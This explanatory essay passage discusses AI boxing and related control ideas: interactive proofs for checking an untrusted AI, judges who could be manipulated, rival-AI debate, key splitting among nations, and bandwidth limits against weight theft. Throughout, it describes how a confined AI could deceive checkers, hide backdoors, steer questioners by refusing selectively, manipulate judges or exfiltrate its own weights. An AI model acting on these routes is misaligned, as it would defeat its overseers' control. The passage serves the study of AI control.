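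Critics of the first point replied that checking is harder when somebody is trying to deceive the checker. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years, and Kempe was not trying to deceive them. Christiano answered that making computer hardware that only seems useful is harder than making useful hardware, and that recognising a good argument against the fake is easier than making the fake. His answer is persuasive for a chip's speed, which people can measure, but less so for hidden behaviour, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors escape every efficient test.

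The usefulness of a box depends largely on how much an AI can contribute before it is too capable to confine, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about this. Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of staying in control if extremely powerful hostile systems were running somewhere, but he expects AI to become very useful, including for safety research, before it becomes that dangerous. Yudkowsky accepts that a box might hold a relatively weak AI, but thinks such an AI could not do enough to matter.

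In 2010, Christiano hoped to use even a very powerful hostile AI. He wrote in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that its answers might make a friendly AI "astronomically easier" to build, so that people would need the box only briefly. Even then, he did not think boxing was a good idea and much preferred that nobody come close to needing it.

### Checking more than a written proof

The keepers in Christiano's 2010 scheme could not trust a "no". The *interactive proof*, a tool from computer science, could help. In it, the checker asks unpredictable questions instead of reading a document.

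Suppose an AI tells a colour-blind keeper that two balls have different colours. The keeper hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the AI whether they changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the AI can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the keeper can be almost certain that the colours differ, which no written document could have shown them.

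A theorem from complexity theory shows that, with this method, a fairly simple checker using secret random numbers can verify the solution to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. One such problem is whether a given proof is the shortest possible and, if others are equally short, the first of them in alphabetical order. The keepers could therefore insist on that proof and make the AI demonstrate that it had not skipped an earlier one.

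The AI might find its side of the exchange too hard to carry out. It could also still refuse to answer, and could influence what people ask next by choosing which questions to refuse. The keepers would need to state their question mathematically. They might manage this for a computer chip, or perhaps a molecular machine, but nobody has done it for "a safe AI".

### Answers that please the judge

When a question cannot be stated mathematically, a person usually has to judge the answer. An AI such as Boxed Myopic AI then learns to give answers that look good to that person.

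Cohen suggested sending in a leading cancer researcher to ask the AI for a research proposal. The researcher would test it outside, learn from any failure, and return for a later episode. Over many rounds, the researcher should become harder to mislead. But if each test took three years, ten rounds would take 30 years.

A machine could replace the judge for some tasks. In another of Cohen's examples, the machine reads the AI's output as a list of amino acids, makes the protein, measures one of its properties and sets the reward accordingly. The AI cannot raise its reward through persuasion, but it has no reason to consider any property that the machine does not measure. The box would also have to contain whatever the machine made.

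Cohen also considered adding a second AI that receives more reward when the first receives less, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Wei Dai objected that an AI about to lose could warn the judge that its opponent was trying to manipulate them. The judge could not then hear the opponent's defence without risking manipulation.

### Customers and rivals

Companies make money from AI by letting customers use it with few restrictions. Rinberg and colleagues guess that OpenAI's models produce about a terabyte of text a day, or 8 trillion bits. A company that sold only 10-bit answers would give up nearly all of this business.

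Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would also make training at least ten times as expensive, even on the optimistic forecast. A company is unlikely to pay this extra cost voluntarily if its competitors do not.

The slowdown also uses up any lead over rivals. If a careful company is two years ahead and its box slows the AI by a factor of 1,000, the AI does about 17.5 hours of normal-speed work before the others catch up. With the threefold slowdown that Terrisse measured for secure multi-party computation (MPC), which excludes network delays, it does eight months' worth. Christiano raised the same concern in 2010, asking whether anybody responsible enough to box such an AI would have one before somebody careless did.

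A box would be easier to adopt if every developer had to use one, but governments would then have to agree on the rule and enforce it.

### Who holds the keys

If a box worked, whoever controlled the secret key and the checker would decide what to ask a superintelligence and who saw the answers. Some of the contest entries show how much power this could bring. Wei Dai described the crime-finding oracle as a way to run a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent a global catastrophe. Another of his entries, a proposal for finding the worst bug in a program, could help people repair software or attack it. Christiano argues in his reply to Yudkowsky that states would see a company with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence.

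One remedy is to divide the key among several nations, much as the kill-switch proposal divides it among custodians. If decrypting an approved answer requires seven of nine countries, a secret alliance would need seven members, but any three countries could block an answer the other six want.

The countries could also use MPC to divide the computation, so that no single country sees what the AI is doing. The same countries could hold the keys and run the computers, or one group could hold the keys while another runs the computers. Using separate groups would make coordination harder, but it would also make it harder for one government to gain control of the whole system.

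Dividing the key controls who can open the box but not what people do with the AI's answers. It also does not prevent a country from secretly building an AI without a box. Other countries would need to inspect its data centres to detect that.

### Bandwidth limits in 2026

Leading AI models in 2026 act as agents that write and run programs, often with access to company files and the internet, which is almost the opposite of how a low-bandwidth oracle would work. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 20 people working on AI safety receive 5 gigabytes a week from models and agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That is 40 billion bits, or the equivalent of 4 billion ten-bit answers.

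Developers rely more on watching what agents do than on restricting what agents can send. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers automatic monitoring of Claude Code within the company and monitoring of proposed changes to its software.

Some developers do limit bandwidth, but they do it to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt argued for this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are very large files, so limiting the data that leaves a company's servers can slow even a thief who has complete control of those servers. In 2025, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among its defences against weight theft by attackers other than governments.

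The limit has to leave room for customers' answers. If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day and its model is also about a terabyte, a thief who uses the whole limit can steal the model in one day. Rinberg and colleagues looked for ways to compress the text so that companies could set a lower limit. A language model can predict which word is likely to come next, so the server needs to send only enough information to correct the prediction. On text from real chatbot conversations, this increased the time needed to steal the model to about five days, and specialised versions of the predicting model increased it to ten. The method with ten yes-or-no questions would increase it to 250 days if it worked reliably, which it does not yet.

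Small files are harder to protect. A company might adapt a public model with a 100-megabyte set of added weights that it wants to keep secret. If the company's normal traffic is a gigabyte a day, a thief could copy the file at that rate in 2.4 hours.

Such limits would also slow an AI that tried to copy its own weights to another computer, but they would not stop it from manipulating people. A limit of 4 gigabytes a day, at which stealing the weights would take 250 days, still allows about six million pages of text a day. Rinberg and colleagues warn that their compression methods do not stop anyone from asking a model for something dangerous.
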